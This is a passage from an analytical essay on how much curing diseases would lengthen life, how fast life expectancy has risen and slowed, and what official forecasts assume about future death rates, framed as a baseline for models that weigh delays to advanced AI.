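A cure for cancer, the example in Kelsey Piper's essay on the costs of caution, would lengthen the average life by less than the number of cancer deaths suggests. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz gave the standard method for calculating the gain in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (1977). The paper begins with two arguments that seem equally sensible. One is that cancer then caused about 350,000 American deaths a year, nearly 18% of the total, so a cure should lower deaths by 18%. The other is that everyone dies of something eventually, so a cure would only lead people to die of heart disease instead. Keyfitz called this the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

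Keyfitz resolved it by asking how long the people saved would live before something else killed them. In the short run, the first argument is almost exactly right. He estimated that if doctors prevented the 30,000 cancer deaths expected in a month, only about 24 of the people saved would die of another cause in that same month. But the survivors would eventually reach ages at which heart disease and other illnesses are common. At 1964 death rates, eliminating cancer would have added 2.265 years, or about 3%, to the life expectancy of American men.

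Progress against other causes of death had lengthened lives much more. Tuberculosis and childbirth killed people who would otherwise have lived for decades, whereas cancer struck only about ten years earlier in life than heart disease. As Keyfitz put it, the remaining causes of death "crowd one on the other", so each further success adds less to life expectancy.

He measured this with a quantity that demographers now call life-table entropy, H. Let l(a) be the proportion of newborns who survive to age a. Life expectancy is the sum of l(a) over all ages, or ∫l(a)da. If death rates at every age change by a small fraction δ, the proportion surviving becomes l(a)^(1+δ), which is approximately l(a) + δ × l(a) × ln l(a). Life expectancy is then multiplied by 1 − δH, where

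H = −∫l(a) ln l(a) da / ∫l(a) da

For a 1% fall in death rates, δ is −0.01, so life expectancy rises by H per cent. If the death rate is the same at every age, H is 1, and life expectancy rises by 1%. If the number of survivors falls in a straight line with age, H is a half. If everyone dies at the same age, H is 0. Biologists also use H to compare how species age, and in *Implications of clonality for ageing research* an H of 1 marks a species whose death rate doesn't rise with age. A constant-hazard model assumes this is true of humans.

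Among American men, H fell from 0.33 in 1930 to 0.21 in 1964, and among women from 0.29 to 0.16. Calculated from the 2024 tables, H is about 0.15 for both sexes together. A 1% fall in death rates therefore now adds about 0.15% to a life expectancy of 79 years, or 0.12 years, close to the 0.11 years from the Gompertz law. *Targeting lifesaving* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1987) shows that the same relation holds when death rates keep falling, so life expectancy grows each year by H times the rate at which they fall.

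As lives get longer, H falls, meaning that a 1% fall in death rates raises life expectancy by a smaller percentage. But the gain in years need not shrink much. Under the Gompertz law, in which adult death rates rise exponentially with age at rate b, a 1% fall in those rates adds about 0.01/b years however long people already live, provided that most of them die old. Each further 1% fall may be harder to achieve.

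Keyfitz also split H among the causes of death. For American men in 1964, a 1% fall in deaths from heart, circulatory and kidney disease would have raised life expectancy by 0.084%, and a 1% fall in cancer deaths would have raised it by 0.030%. In 1930, a 1% fall in deaths from respiratory tuberculosis would have raised it by 0.019%, slightly more than the same fall in cancer deaths, but by 1964 the effect was almost zero. He suggested that funders could direct medical research by multiplying each cause's figure by the share of its deaths that a given sum could prevent.

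Later estimates for eliminating a whole disease are somewhat higher than 2.265 years. A US government report, *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), found that a newborn had a 31% chance of eventually dying of heart disease and a 22% chance of dying of cancer. Eliminating heart disease would add almost 4 years to life expectancy, and eliminating cancer more than 3. Dividing the years gained by the chance of dying of each disease suggests that each person saved from it would live an average of 13 or 14 years longer. The average gain over everyone is much smaller because most people would not have died of that disease.

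The gain from curing one disease also depends on how well medicine treats the others. According to *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*, eliminating cancer in Japan would have added 2.02 years to men's life expectancy in 1965 and 3.84 years in 1995. For women, the gain rose from 1.98 to 2.76 years. We would expect such a rise partly because, when fewer people die of strokes and other diseases, people saved from cancer would live longer.

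For the same reason, curing several diseases together adds more years than the sum of the gains from curing each alone. Suppose heart disease accounted for 31% of the death rate at every adult age and cancer for 22%. Under the Gompertz law, eliminating heart disease alone would add 4.0 years and eliminating cancer alone would add 2.7, for a sum of 6.7 years. Eliminating both would cut death rates by 53% and add 8.1 years. If AI cured one disease after another, the later cures would therefore add more than they would have alone. The total would still fall far short of doubling the length of life unless the cures covered nearly everything that kills old people.

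All these estimates assume that the causes of death are independent, so that people saved from cancer are otherwise as healthy as anyone else their age. Keyfitz thought they would probably be frailer, so he treated his figures as upper limits. He wrote that if cancer and heart disease both result from the ageing of the body's cells, eliminating either might make little difference, and medicine would do better to target ageing itself.

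His distinction between the short and the long run also applies to the death rate of a whole population. Halving American death rates at every age would at first halve the number of deaths, but deaths would rise again as the population grew older. In a population of constant size, the yearly death rate settles at 1 divided by life expectancy. Life expectancy would rise from 79 to 87, so the death rate would settle at 1/87, or 1.15%, only 9% below the original 1/79, or 1.27%. In Jones's model, by contrast, the death rate stays at half its old level forever.

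### How a constant death rate misplaces deaths

In Bostrom's model, a constant death rate makes sense after superintelligence arrives, because rejuvenation would by then have stopped people from ageing. It is harder to justify for the years before the launch, when people still age normally.

Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year for that period implies more than three times as many deaths as actually occur, though he doesn't make this comparison. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the approximate population in 2024, his rate means 205 million deaths a year, while the 170,000 deaths a day he cites come to 62 million a year. Over ten years, 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%, of the people now alive would die at his rate, compared with roughly 8% at the actual rate.

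The model can have the right average length of life despite having far too many early deaths, because far too many late deaths offset them. With a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, about 8% of the people now alive would still be alive in 100 years, including 8% of today's 90-year-olds.

No constant death rate can match both the number of deaths and the length of life. A rate of 0.76% would match the 62 million deaths, but it would give people an average of 132 more years. Jones's 1% is fairly close to the world's actual death rate, but it implies a life expectancy of 100 years. A model can match both only if its death rates rise with age.

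The early deaths matter most for a decision about delay. In Bostrom's model, about a fifth of the people now alive die during the 9.4-year wait in the earlier example. At the actual death rate, about 7% would. The people who really die in those years are mostly old, but that doesn't reduce the loss per death in the model. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would give every survivor the same 1,400 years on average, whatever their age, so a 90-year-old who dies during the wait loses as much as a 20-year-old. Correcting the number of deaths therefore makes the loss from a short wait considerably smaller than in the model, which favours a longer wait. The correction shrinks for waits of many decades, because the people now alive would by then be old and dying at much more than the model's 2.5% a year.

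## How fast life expectancy has risen and whether the gains are slowing

The highest period life expectancy for women in any country rose at a nearly constant rate of 2.5 years per decade from 1840 to 2000, according to *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002). Swedish women held the record in 1840, at 46 years, and Japanese women held it in 2016, at more than 87 (Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, 2020, *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*).

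Experts kept predicting that life expectancy would soon level off. In 1947 American forecasters thought that white men in the United States could reach a life expectancy of at most 72.1 years by 2000, but these men passed that level well before then. In 1973 the demographer Frejka put the most likely limit at 77.5 years, almost ten years below what Japanese women have since reached. Oeppen and Vaupel collected such failed forecasts in a longer version of their paper for the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006). They thought the sensible forecast was that record life expectancy would keep rising at the same pace, reaching 100 years by about 2060.

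They attributed the trend to a combination of income, nutrition, sanitation, education and medicine, in proportions that changed over time. They thought richer and better-educated populations, with ever more researchers and doctors, would keep finding ways to postpone death.

In the same Swedish Social Insurance Agency volume, the demographer Ronald Lee checked whether record life expectancy has risen in a straight line. Women's record rose by 0.24 years per year between 1840 and 1900, by 0.27 between 1900 and 1950, and by 0.23 between 1950 and 2000. Men's rose by only 0.15 per year in that last period. When Lee fitted a curve to the women's records instead of a line, the yearly gain more than doubled between 1840 and about 1925 and then fell substantially. He thought one could argue for either the line or the curve. The French study *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months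 every year?* rejects the straight line, finding that life expectancy rose faster while medicine and public health were defeating infectious diseases than during the later "cardiovascular revolution", when deaths from heart disease and stroke fell.

Even if record life expectancy rose in a straight line, it would be a poor forecast for any one country, because the country holding the record keeps changing. American women's life expectancy was about ten years below the record in 1900, less than a year below it in 1950 and about five years below it in 2000.

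### From saving children to saving the old

Before 1950, most of the gain in record life expectancy came from lower death rates among the young. After that, it came mainly from lower death rates among people over 65. A 65-year-old Japanese woman could expect to live 13 more years in 1950 and 22 more years by the early 2000s. Her chance of living to 100 rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

In Sweden, the death rate of 85-year-olds hardly changed before 1950. Since then, Vaupel and colleagues report, a Swedish woman's risk of dying at 85 has dropped from about 17% to 7%, and an American woman's from 14% to 7%. They also point to German reunification as a natural experiment. Until 1990, old people in East Germany died at higher rates than those in the West, but the gap above age 65 closed quickly after reunification. Better conditions evidently lower death rates even among people who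 have spent most of their lives without them.

The straight line therefore depended on a shift from saving young lives to saving older ones. Lee simulated what would have happened in Sweden if the death rate at each age had fallen steadily at its average speed between 1861 and 1961. Life expectancy rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as fewer young lives were left to save. Real life expectancy kept its pace because death rates among the old began to fall faster at about the time that child deaths were running out. Lee could not explain this coincidence, so he saw no reason to expect that the line would continue, or that it wouldn't.

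Rich countries now have few deaths among the young left to prevent. If all further gains came from adults, their death rates would have to fall by about 2.3% every year for life expectancy to keep rising by 2.5 years per decade. This assumes the Gompertz law, under which death rates rise exponentially with age.

### The case for a ceiling

S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued since 1990 that such a pace cannot last. He and his colleagues studied how far death rates would have to fall for people to live decades longer. In an op-ed, *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, he recalls their surprise at finding that even curing every fatal disease would raise life expectancy only to about 90. They predicted that it would level off at around 85 (88 for women and 82 for men). He attributes this limit to ageing itself, which produces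 new diseases faster the longer people live.

In 2024 he and three co-authors tested the prediction in the journal *Nature Aging*. They examined how death rates and life expectancy changed between 1990 and 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain), as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, the gains slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, and life expectancy in the United States at times fell. The researchers thought South Korea and Hong Kong were exceptions because they had made most of their progress only in the past 25 years.

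Gains in life expectancy have slowed, but how large the slowdown looks depends on the benchmark. Olshansky's team tested for "radical life extension", meaning gains of about three years per decade, so a country could have kept pace with Oeppen and Vaupel's line and still failed the test. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* gives an average gain of six and a half years in the longest-lived populations since 1990. Over 29 years, that is 2.2 years per decade, only a little less than the historical record. South Korea's rapid catching up raises the average, and the evidence for a slowdown is that gains were smaller towards the end of the period.

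In the study's estimates, 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in Hong Kong in 2019 would reach 100 if death rates stayed at that year's levels, as would 3.1% of girls and 1.3% of boys born in the United States. These figures allow for no medical progress during the children's lives. Vaupel and colleagues instead assume that life expectancy will keep rising by two years per decade, in which case half of the Americans born in 2015 will reach 100 and half of the Japanese will reach 108. The estimates differ mainly because Vaupel and colleagues assume a great deal of future progress.

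Japan's recent figures support Olshansky's view. Its health ministry put women's life expectancy at 87.14 years in 2016 and 87.13 in 2024, just below the 88 at which he expected women to level off. The pandemic explains some of this, since the figure had reached 87.7 in 2020 before falling. But Japan had led the world for three decades, and eight years without a net gain is a clear departure from the linear trend.

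The dispute is partly about arithmetic. In 2001 Olshansky and two colleagues argued that as lives lengthen, each further year of life expectancy requires a larger reduction in death rates. Oeppen and Vaupel replied that if death rates keep falling by the same percentage, life expectancy keeps rising by the same number of years. This is correct for populations in which nearly everyone dies old. Olshansky doubts that medicine can keep death rates falling that way unless treatments slow ageing. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", leaving open the possibility of such treatments.

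People often confuse this ceiling on the average with a limit on the longest possible life. The longest life on record is still that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. The ageing researcher William Mair notes in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that maximum lifespan has not changed even though the average has risen. But Vaupel and colleagues argue that long gaps between records are normal, as one earlier record stood for 52 years. They also cite evidence that the yearly risk of death levels off at about 50% somewhere after age 105 or 110, which would mean that there is no fixed maximum age. The question hardly matters for the medical baseline, because so few people live that long. The baseline depends far more on how fast death rates fall for people in their sixties, seventies and eighties.

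### What happens to people already born

Period life expectancy can mislead about trends as well as levels. A war or epidemic can lower it for a few years without much affecting how long a generation lives. Andrade and colleagues therefore asked how long the people born in each year from 1939 to 2000 will live on average, in 23 rich countries with low death rates.

Nobody can yet observe the full lifespans of everyone born in 1940 or 2000, so INED's *Declining improvement in life expectancy over the generations* uses actual death rates up to the present for each birth year and forecasts the rest. People born in 1940 had reached age 85 by 2025, which left about 20 years to forecast. For those born in 2000, about 80 years remained. The researchers used six forecasting methods to guard against the quirks of any one. Four of them, including the widely used Lee–Carter method and the United Nations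 projections, forecast death rates for each calendar year, and the researchers then picked out the rates each generation would face as it aged. The other two forecast each generation's death rates directly.

Life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year for people born between 1900 and 1938. If that pace had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six methods give a slower rise of between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, 37 to 52% less. In the median country, the pace drops from 0.48 to between 0.20 and 0.27. None of the generations studied reaches an average life expectancy of 100.

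Forecasts of this kind have often been too pessimistic, so the study tested its methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lives are nearly complete. The Lee–Carter method would have underestimated life expectancy in the leading country by an average of 2.4 years. Its forecasts for the next 20 birth years fall 3.0 years short of the old trend, so a similar bias could explain much of that slowdown. A newer method, CP-splines, was off by less than 0.4 years in the test, and its forecasts fall 2.75 years short of the trend, so bias could explain very little of the slowdown it forecasts. CP-splines also forecasts the smallest slowdown, 37%, which is a reason to prefer the lower end of the range.

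The age breakdown tells more about medicine than the headline does. For Switzerland, often the leading country in these forecasts, the researchers split the average gain per birth year among age groups. They then repeated the calculation with death rates falling twice as fast as forecast:

| Age group | Gain per birth year, born 1900–1938 (years) | Gain per birth year, born 1939–2000 (years) | The same, if death rates fall twice as fast |
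|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 60 and over | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Slower improvement in the death rate of children under five accounts for 0.17 of the 0.32 years by which the gain shrinks. In the early twentieth century, each new generation lost noticeably fewer small children than the one before. By the end of the century, so few died that there was little room for further improvement. Even the youngest people in the study were past 20, so this part of the slowdown reflects recorded deaths rather than forecasts, and no future treatment can change it.

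The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about progress against the diseases of old age. People over 60 account for only 5% of it, with their contribution falling from 0.11 to 0.09 years per birth year. Even that small drop comes from forecasts that extend past trends, because most people in the later generations have not yet grown old. If death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the over-60s would add 0.21 years per birth year, nearly double what they added for the generations born before 1939. The total gain would still be smaller than it was for those generations, but only because so few children now die that preventing more of their deaths would add little.

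Héctor Pifarré i Arolas, a co-author of the study, says in La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely* that the result holds "in the absence of any major breakthroughs that significantly extend human life". The result is therefore a reasonable baseline for medicine without such breakthroughs, but it is not evidence of how likely they are.

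### Whether the leaders are still advancing

If life expectancy were approaching a biological limit, gains should slow first in the places closest to it. Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research discuss this point in *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy* (2024), their reply to Olshansky's paper. They accept that further progress will be difficult, but they want forecasters to also consider more hopeful scenarios based on the longest-lived groups within countries.

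Olshansky doubts that such groups reveal much about everyone else. He writes that some people can run a mile in under four minutes, but most can't, however hard they train. The comparison works better for a handful of people with unusual genes than for whole regions, whose inhabitants differ from their neighbours mainly in how they live and what care they receive.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes death rates from 1992 to 2019 in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries, home to about 400 million people. In the average region, men gained 101 days of life expectancy per year in the 1990s but only 65 in the 2010s, and women's gains fell from 72 days to 40. Gains fell less in the longest-lived tenth of regions, from 90 days per year to 77 for men and from 60 to 44 for women. They fell most in the shortest-lived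 tenth, from 129 days per year to 59 for men and from 94 to 39 for women.

A biological limit does not easily explain this pattern, because the regions furthest from any limit slowed down most. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that the leaders' progress has been remarkably stable and that life expectancy has not yet reached its limits. "Stable" overstates it, since the yearly gain for women in the leading regions fell by more than a quarter. The regions in the top tenth also change from year to year. The researchers found that the regions that led in the 1990s slowed down too, and that the top tenth kept up its gains partly because faster-improving regions replaced them. Western inner London rose from 132nd place to first for men between 2005 and 2019, and Paris from 45th to fourth for women. Some of that rise may reflect healthier and richer people moving in.

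These results are consistent with Andrade's. Both papers, which share Carlo Giovanni Camarda as an author, find that gains have slowed across rich countries. The regional data also show that much of the recent slowdown comes from places falling behind the life expectancy their neighbours have already reached.

Even rich countries have considerable room to raise life expectancy without any new science. A 75-year-old woman has an average of 15.8 years left in Japan but 13.9 in Sweden, a rich country with universal health care, according to *Understanding Japan's mortality advantage*. The gap is wider for the United States. In 2019, only the top 5% of countries reached a life expectancy of 85.6 years for women and 81.3 for men, according to *From sex differences to sex inequalities in life expectancy*. Even in 2024, the American average for both sexes was about four years below the midpoint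 of those two figures.

### American stagnation, the pandemic and the rebound

American life expectancy barely rose in the years before Covid-19, from 78.7 years in 2010 to 78.8 in 2019, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. The pandemic cut it to 76.4 in 2021, but it had recovered to 79.0 by 2024. Global life expectancy had almost returned to its 2019 level by 2023.

The pandemic seems to have lowered life expectancy sharply but temporarily. Even so, American life expectancy rose by only 0.3 years between 2010 and 2024. It would have risen by about 1.5 years if adult death rates had fallen by a steady 1% a year.

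A long trend can fail badly in a single country, as three forecasts from around the turn of the century show. Lee's chapter for the Swedish Social Insurance Agency compares their figures for American life expectancy in 2030. The demographer White extended the linear trend in 21 industrial countries and forecast 83.3 years. The Lee–Carter method, which Lee helped invent, gave about 81.8, and the US Social Security Administration forecast about 79.5, which currently looks the most accurate. To reach White's figure, American life expectancy would now have to rise by about 0.7 years every year, roughly three times the historical pace.

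Researchers disagree about which age groups were responsible for the stagnation. Bonnet and colleagues cite work attributing the stagnation to rising drug deaths and the failure to reduce deaths from heart disease. Vaupel and colleagues emphasise deaths before 65, including those from opioids, and note that older Americans' death rates kept falling. An editorial, *Analyzing potential shifts in life expectancy*, explains why the answer depends on the method. Abrams and colleagues compared American death rates after 2010 with what they would have been if the previous decade's trends had continued, and found that older people accounted for more of the missing gain. Polizzi and Dowd used the trends in other rich countries as the benchmark and found the opposite. The first method shows a large shortfall among older Americans because their death rates had fallen quickly before 2010, while the second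 shows a large one among working-age Americans because they did much worse than their counterparts abroad.

The distinction affects how much we can infer about medical progress from the American record. Overdoses kill many people whom existing medicine could keep alive, so a rise in overdose deaths can hide progress in treating disease. A stall in the decline of heart disease deaths is more worrying, because falling cardiovascular death rates drove much of the earlier gain in life expectancy at older ages.

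National averages also hide large regional differences. *All-Cause Mortality and Life Expectancy by Birth Cohort Across US States* estimates that in some western and north-eastern states, life expectancy is more than 30 years higher for people born in 2000 than for those born in 1900. In parts of the South, the estimated gain for women over the same century is less than two years, even though they had the same medical discoveries to draw on.

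### How fast death rates have fallen at older ages

For the medical baseline, the most useful part of this record is the speed at which death rates have fallen among people old enough to die in large numbers. Bonnet and colleagues give the average yearly fall in the risk of dying within three age ranges, across all 450 European regions:

| Age range | Men, 1990s | Men, 2000s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2000s | Women, 2010s |
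|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–54 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 55–74 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 75–84 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The slowdown is concentrated among people aged 55 to 74. Death rates among people over 75 fell about as fast in the 2010s as in the 1990s, which suggests that ageing isn't the obstacle, since it should have slowed progress among the oldest first. The researchers suspect causes largely outside medicine. Women in western Germany took up smoking later than women elsewhere and are now dying of it. Men in eastern Germany still suffer the effects of the economic upheaval of the early 1990s. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* suggests that people in Scotland who were young during the mass unemployment of the early 1980s may also have carried worse health into later life. Such effects can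 last for decades, but they should fade as healthier generations reach the same ages.

Longer records give similar rates. Swedish women's risk of dying at 85 fell from 17% in 1950 to 7% in 2018, an average of 1.3% a year. For American women of that age, the risk fell by 1.0% a year. At 95, American women's risk fell from 31% to 22%, or only 0.5% a year.

Japan shows how fast death rates can fall in a rich country at its best. Vaupel and colleagues calculate that an 80-year-old Japanese woman in 2016 had the same risk of dying as a 67-year-old 50 years earlier. Under the Gompertz law, that 13-year shift means death rates at about that age fell by roughly 2.4% a year. For American women the shift was six years, or about 1.1% a year. Japan was still catching up with the leading countries in 1966, and its recent standstill suggests the faster rate may be hard to repeat.

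This record supports a central estimate that death rates among people over about 65 in rich countries would fall by 1 to 1.5% a year, adding 1.1 to 1.6 years to life expectancy per decade. A fall of 0.5% a year would be slightly slower than even the 0.7% recorded for European women aged 55 to 74 in the 2010s. A fall of about 2.5% a year would match Japan's best half-century and be just enough to keep life expectancy rising along Oeppen and Vaupel's line.

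## What official forecasts assume about future death rates

Models that weigh AI's risks need a forecast of future death rates. Pension systems need one too, because they pay people until they die. The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension, project its finances 75 years ahead and publish how fast they expect death rates to fall. The United Nations forecasts death rates to project populations, and health researchers do so to estimate which diseases hospitals will have to treat. These forecasts come close to a baseline for medical progress without advanced AI, because they extend or adjust past trends without allowing for a technology that could disrupt those trends.

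### The Lee–Carter method

The demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published their method for forecasting American death rates in 1992, and many later methods build on it. It rests on one equation:

ln m(x, t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t)

Here m(x, t) is the death rate at age x in year t. The forecaster takes the logarithm of every entry in a table of past death rates, which has one row for each age and one column for each year. The average of each row is a(x), which describes how mortality usually varies with age. The index k(t) measures how high mortality was overall in year t, and b(x) measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds when k changes. The forecaster chooses b and k to fit the table as closely as possible, and fixes their scale by making the values of b add up to 1.

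Forecasters keep a(x) and b(x) fixed and extend k(t) into the future. In *Thirty years on*, a review of the method, Basellini, Camarda and Booth (2023) note that k almost always follows a straight line. Forecasters usually assume that k will keep falling by its average past amount each year, plus or minus random shocks. Suppose k falls by 1 a year. If b is 0.012 at age 70, the death rate at that age falls by about 1.2% a year and is 45% lower after 50 years. If b is 0.005 at age 90, the death rate falls by about 0.5% a year and is 22% lower after 50 years.

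The equation contains no term for medicine. Antibiotics, vaccines and heart drugs affect the forecast only because they helped lower k in the past. Extending the line therefore in effect assumes that future advances will reduce mortality about as much as past ones did and arrive about as often, without breakthroughs speeding up the decline or a shortage of new advances slowing it. The method also assumes that death rates at different ages will keep falling at the same speeds relative to one another, which fits poorly with the twentieth-century shift from saving children to saving old people.

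The starting year matters too, because the average yearly change in k depends only on its first and last values. Lee and Carter long recommended starting in 1900, but in 2015 they suggested 1950, which gives faster progress for people over 65.

### Why the Social Security trustees expect slower progress

The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) assumes in its central case that American death rates, adjusted for age and sex, will fall by an average of 0.73% a year between 2025 and 2100, compared with 1.00% a year between 1900 and 2024. The trustees also calculate a slow case of 0.25% and a fast one of 1.28%. They call the slow case "low-cost" because a pension system saves money when people die sooner.

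*The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026) explains the trustees' central figure, which is based on a separate rate of improvement for each of six groups of causes of death. Cardiovascular death rates fell by about 2.1% a year between 1979 and 2024, and the trustees expect them to fall by 1.6% a year in the long run. For cancer they expect a decline of 0.9 to 1.0% a year, which is close to the past rate for men and faster than the past rate for women. Recorded death rates from dementia rose by about 7% a year over the same period, but the trustees assume they will eventually fall by 0.1% a year.

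Forecasting each cause of death separately tends to produce a slowdown in the decline of total mortality, even if progress against every disease continues at the same pace. Suppose one disease accounts for half of all deaths and its death rate falls by 2% a year, while the death rate from everything else doesn't change. Total mortality at first falls by 1% a year. After 50 years the disease accounts for only 27% of deaths, so total mortality falls by 0.53% a year. The Lee–Carter method doesn't produce this slowdown when forecasters apply it to all causes together. Forecasts that include the slowdown assume that medicine won't start making progress against the remaining diseases, though it has repeatedly done so in the past. The actuaries expect research to shift towards neglected causes, but they allow for only modest results.

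The actuaries also argue that the great advances of the last century, such as antibiotics, clean water, access to doctors, blood pressure drugs and rising living standards, will contribute much less in future. American health spending grew from 5% of GDP in 1960 to 18% in 2024, and it cannot keep growing at that pace. More people will have been obese for decades by the time they reach old age. The actuaries accept that slowing ageing itself may be possible but see "no clear evidence that it will be achieved" within 75 years.

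The spending argument seems the strongest of these because it does not require guessing what scientists will discover. The list of past advances is weaker evidence, since a forecaster in 1950 could have made the same argument about antibiotics and clean water and would have missed the later fall in heart disease.

Medical experts were not consistently more hopeful than the actuaries. In a 2016 study at Johns Hopkins University, researchers and clinicians expected cardiovascular death rates among people over 85 to fall by 0.5 to 0.6% a year between 2009 and 2040. The trustees assume a long-run decline of 1.5% a year for that group.

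### The dissenters

The independent board that advises Social Security regularly appoints technical panels to review the trustees' assumptions. The 2015 and 2019 panels both recommended assuming that death rates will fall by 1% a year in the long run. Much of their disagreement with the trustees concerns younger people. For people over 65, the 2019 panel's advice implied a fall of 0.87% a year, compared with 0.63% in the trustees' latest long-run assumptions. The 2019 panel expected little or no improvement in the near term.

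The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) extrapolates from past trends. It assumes that from 2024 to 2028, death rates in each five-year age group will change at roughly the disappointing pace of 2010–2019. After that, each group's rate returns to its average pace of decline between 1950 and 2019. Projected life expectancy rises from 79.0 years in 2026 to 82.3 in 2056. The trustees use a quite different method, but their latest figure for 2056 is 81.7, only 0.6 years lower.

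The US Census Bureau's 2023 projections show life expectancy rising from 80.2 years in 2026 to 83.8 in 2056. That gain of 3.6 years is only slightly more than the Congressional Budget Office's 3.3. The bureau's figure for 2056 is higher than the budget office's mostly because its figure for 2026 was already higher.

Economists at Boston College's Center for Retirement Research find the mortality assumption in the 2026 trustees' report unpersuasive, and think it helps hide how much the system's finances have worsened. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, is more pessimistic than the trustees. IHME (2024) forecasts that American life expectancy will rise from 78.3 years in 2022 to 79.9 in 2035 and only 80.4 in 2050, and that the country will fall from 49th to 66th place in the world.

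### Forecasts for the whole world

The United Nations' latest forecast, the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*, puts global life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2024, up from a pandemic low of 70.9. Its central projection for 2054 is about 77.4 years. The UN's demographers base each country's projection on countries that reached the same life expectancy earlier. In those countries, life expectancy rose fastest in the middle of the range and more slowly as it got higher.

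IHME leads the Global Burden of Disease study, which produces a more detailed forecast. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* predicts that global life expectancy will rise from 73.6 years in 2022 to 78.2 in 2050 (95% uncertainty range 75.2 to 80.3). The predicted increase averages 0.16 years per year, compared with 0.27 between 1990 and 2019.

The researchers forecast 220 causes of death one by one. For most causes, the predicted death rate depends on a country's income, education and fertility, on a time trend, and on exposure to risks such as smoking, high blood pressure and polluted air. The model has no separate variable for new medicine, so its past effects are mostly included in the time trend. The researchers also include trends in total mortality that these factors don't explain, but they assume those trends fade, with about 37% of the original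 pace left after ten years. Where death rates have been falling faster than the model can explain, this assumption makes the predicted decline slow down over time.

The forecast also covers years lived in poor health, which it combines with years lost to early death in a single measure, the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. In 2022 the largest causes of DALYs were heart disease, conditions of newborn babies, stroke and lung infections. In the forecast for 2050 they are heart disease, stroke, diabetes and chronic lung disease. Life expectancy is forecast to rise by 4.3 years for women and 4.9 for men by then, but healthy life expectancy by only 2.8 and 3.4 years. Anyone who adjusts for quality of life, as Bostrom does in one version of his model, should therefore count the baseline's extra years at less than full value.

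Three alternative scenarios show how much health could improve without any new treatment. The first removes unsafe water, poor sanitation and indoor smoke by 2050 and assumes rapid cuts in carbon emissions. The second removes smoking, poor diet, obesity, and high blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. The third removes childhood malnutrition and extends common vaccines to every child. Together they would reduce DALYs in 2050 by 15.4% compared with the main forecast. The reduction ranges from 10.4% in rich countries to 23.9% in north Africa and the Middle East, where the second scenario alone would achieve 23.2%. The scenarios do not account for cost or feasibility, so these reductions are closer to upper limits than to predictions.

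Some well-known forecasts assume no medical progress. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* points out that the cancer database GLOBOCAN forecasts 18.3 million cancer deaths in 2050 by holding cancer rates constant while the population grows and ages. Using that forecast as a baseline for progress without AI would overstate what AI could add.

The table compares the main forecasts. Entries marked "about" use the Gompertz law rule that a 1% annual fall in adult death rates adds roughly 1.1 years to life expectancy per decade. The rule doesn't work for the world as a whole because many deaths still occur in childhood.

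| Forecast | Period | Annual fall in death rates | Life expectancy gained per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, United Nations | 2024–2054 | – | 1.4 years |
| World, Global Burden of Disease | 2022–2050 | – | 1.6 years |
| US, Social Security Trustees | 2025–2100 | 0.73% | about 0.8 years |
| US, technical panels of 2015 and 2019 | Long run | 1% | about 1.1 years |
| US, Congressional Budget Office | 2026–2056 | about 1.0% | 1.1 years |
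| US, Census Bureau | 2026–2056 | about 1.1% | 1.2 years |
| US, IHME | 2022–2050 | about 0.7% | 0.8 years |

All the American forecasts have death rates falling by between 0.7 and 1.1% a year. For people over 65, the trustees' and the 2019 panel's forecasts are both below the 1 to 1.5% that the longer record in rich countries supports. The United States has done worse than most rich countries, so its official forecasts are conservative estimates of what medicine can achieve elsewhere.

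### Catching up without new discoveries

The world forecasts show larger gains than the American ones mainly because most people live in places where existing medicine has not yet had its full effect. In the UN figures for 2026 from INED, Africa and Asia have 78% of the world's population, while Europe and Northern America have 14%. Out of every 1,000 babies born, 42 die before their first birthday in Africa, compared with 3 in Europe and 26 worldwide.

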